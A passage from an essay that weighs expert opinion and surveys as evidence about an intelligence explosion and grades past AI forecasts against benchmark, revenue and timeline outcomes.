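The third row is different because careful study should expose flaws in a bad argument more often than in a good one. But few mainstream researchers have studied the argument carefully. The AAAI panel of 2009 came closest, and it published almost no reasons for its scepticism. The 47% who called the argument unlikely in 2023 were answering one question in a long survey. Their answers are stronger evidence against the hypothesis than silence would be, but much weaker than the third row suggests.

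The last row applies to frontier labs today. People there would probably be the first to notice if AI were about to transform AI research, so their silence would be real evidence against the hypothesis. They talk about it a lot, but they probably would even if it were false, given who joins the labs and what the companies sell, so their talk shouldn't raise its probability much.

The same reasoning applies to the absence of an explosion so far. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years without recursive self-improvement should lower our probability of near-term catastrophe. But machines could do no useful AI research for most of that time, so the delay is evidence against early predicted dates, including Good's, but hardly against his argument. The coming years will be much more informative, because if AI systems do most AI research for several years and progress doesn't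 accelerate, that will be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

The number of researchers who hold a view can also mislead, because their opinions may not be independent. If a hundred researchers reject an idea because their teachers did, their views add little evidence beyond the teachers' own. The same is true of a hundred believers who share an office. Field and colleagues found signs of such dependence on both sides, as participants generally said that their colleagues thought much as they did.

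### How good are experts' forecasts?

How much to trust experts on the future of AI also depends on how well they have predicted it before. They clearly failed to predict progress on the hard programming problems in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of late 2025. The median expert expected a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. A reader pointed out that this version of the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still far too low, but the jump was less dramatic than the percentages make it seem.

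The same thing happened in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the longest task, by METR's measure, that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

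Longer-range forecasts have been unstable. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. A change this large suggests that the earlier forecast rested on little evidence, although ChatGPT was a good reason to revise it and the later survey's wider sample may account for some of the difference.

People who followed AI closely and expected fast progress made better forecasts, at least of AI's test results. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Many were junior AI professionals, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

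| What they predicted | Level when they predicted | Median prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
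| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. They greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be chance, so the short-term predictions don't show which group is right about the longer term.

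Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes a wider comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the result favors his earlier view, though he reports that his own forecasts also underestimated the pace.

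Bold forecasts have also failed recently. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five predictions it has settled. Two of the misses were Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is anonymous and selects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how reliable forecasters are in general. Another miss was the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic, the share passed 90% by September 2026, so he was off by less than a year there.

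The *AI 2027* forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, they decided around the start of 2026 that progress was slower than in their scenario. They moved fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. By November they had sharply shortened their forecasts again. That month, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Revising forecasts in response to evidence is good, but shifts of several years within a single year show how uncertain these dates are.

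The founders of the field expected human-level machines decades too early, while recent experts have mostly underestimated how much AI would improve over a year or two, so no simple correction fits all these errors. The recent underestimates are a reason to doubt experts who are confident that progress will be slow, but only a weak reason to expect an explosion. Someone who predicted that AI would score 14% on a programming test and then saw it score 33% was wrong about programming. They may still be right that improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, which none of these forecasts tested.
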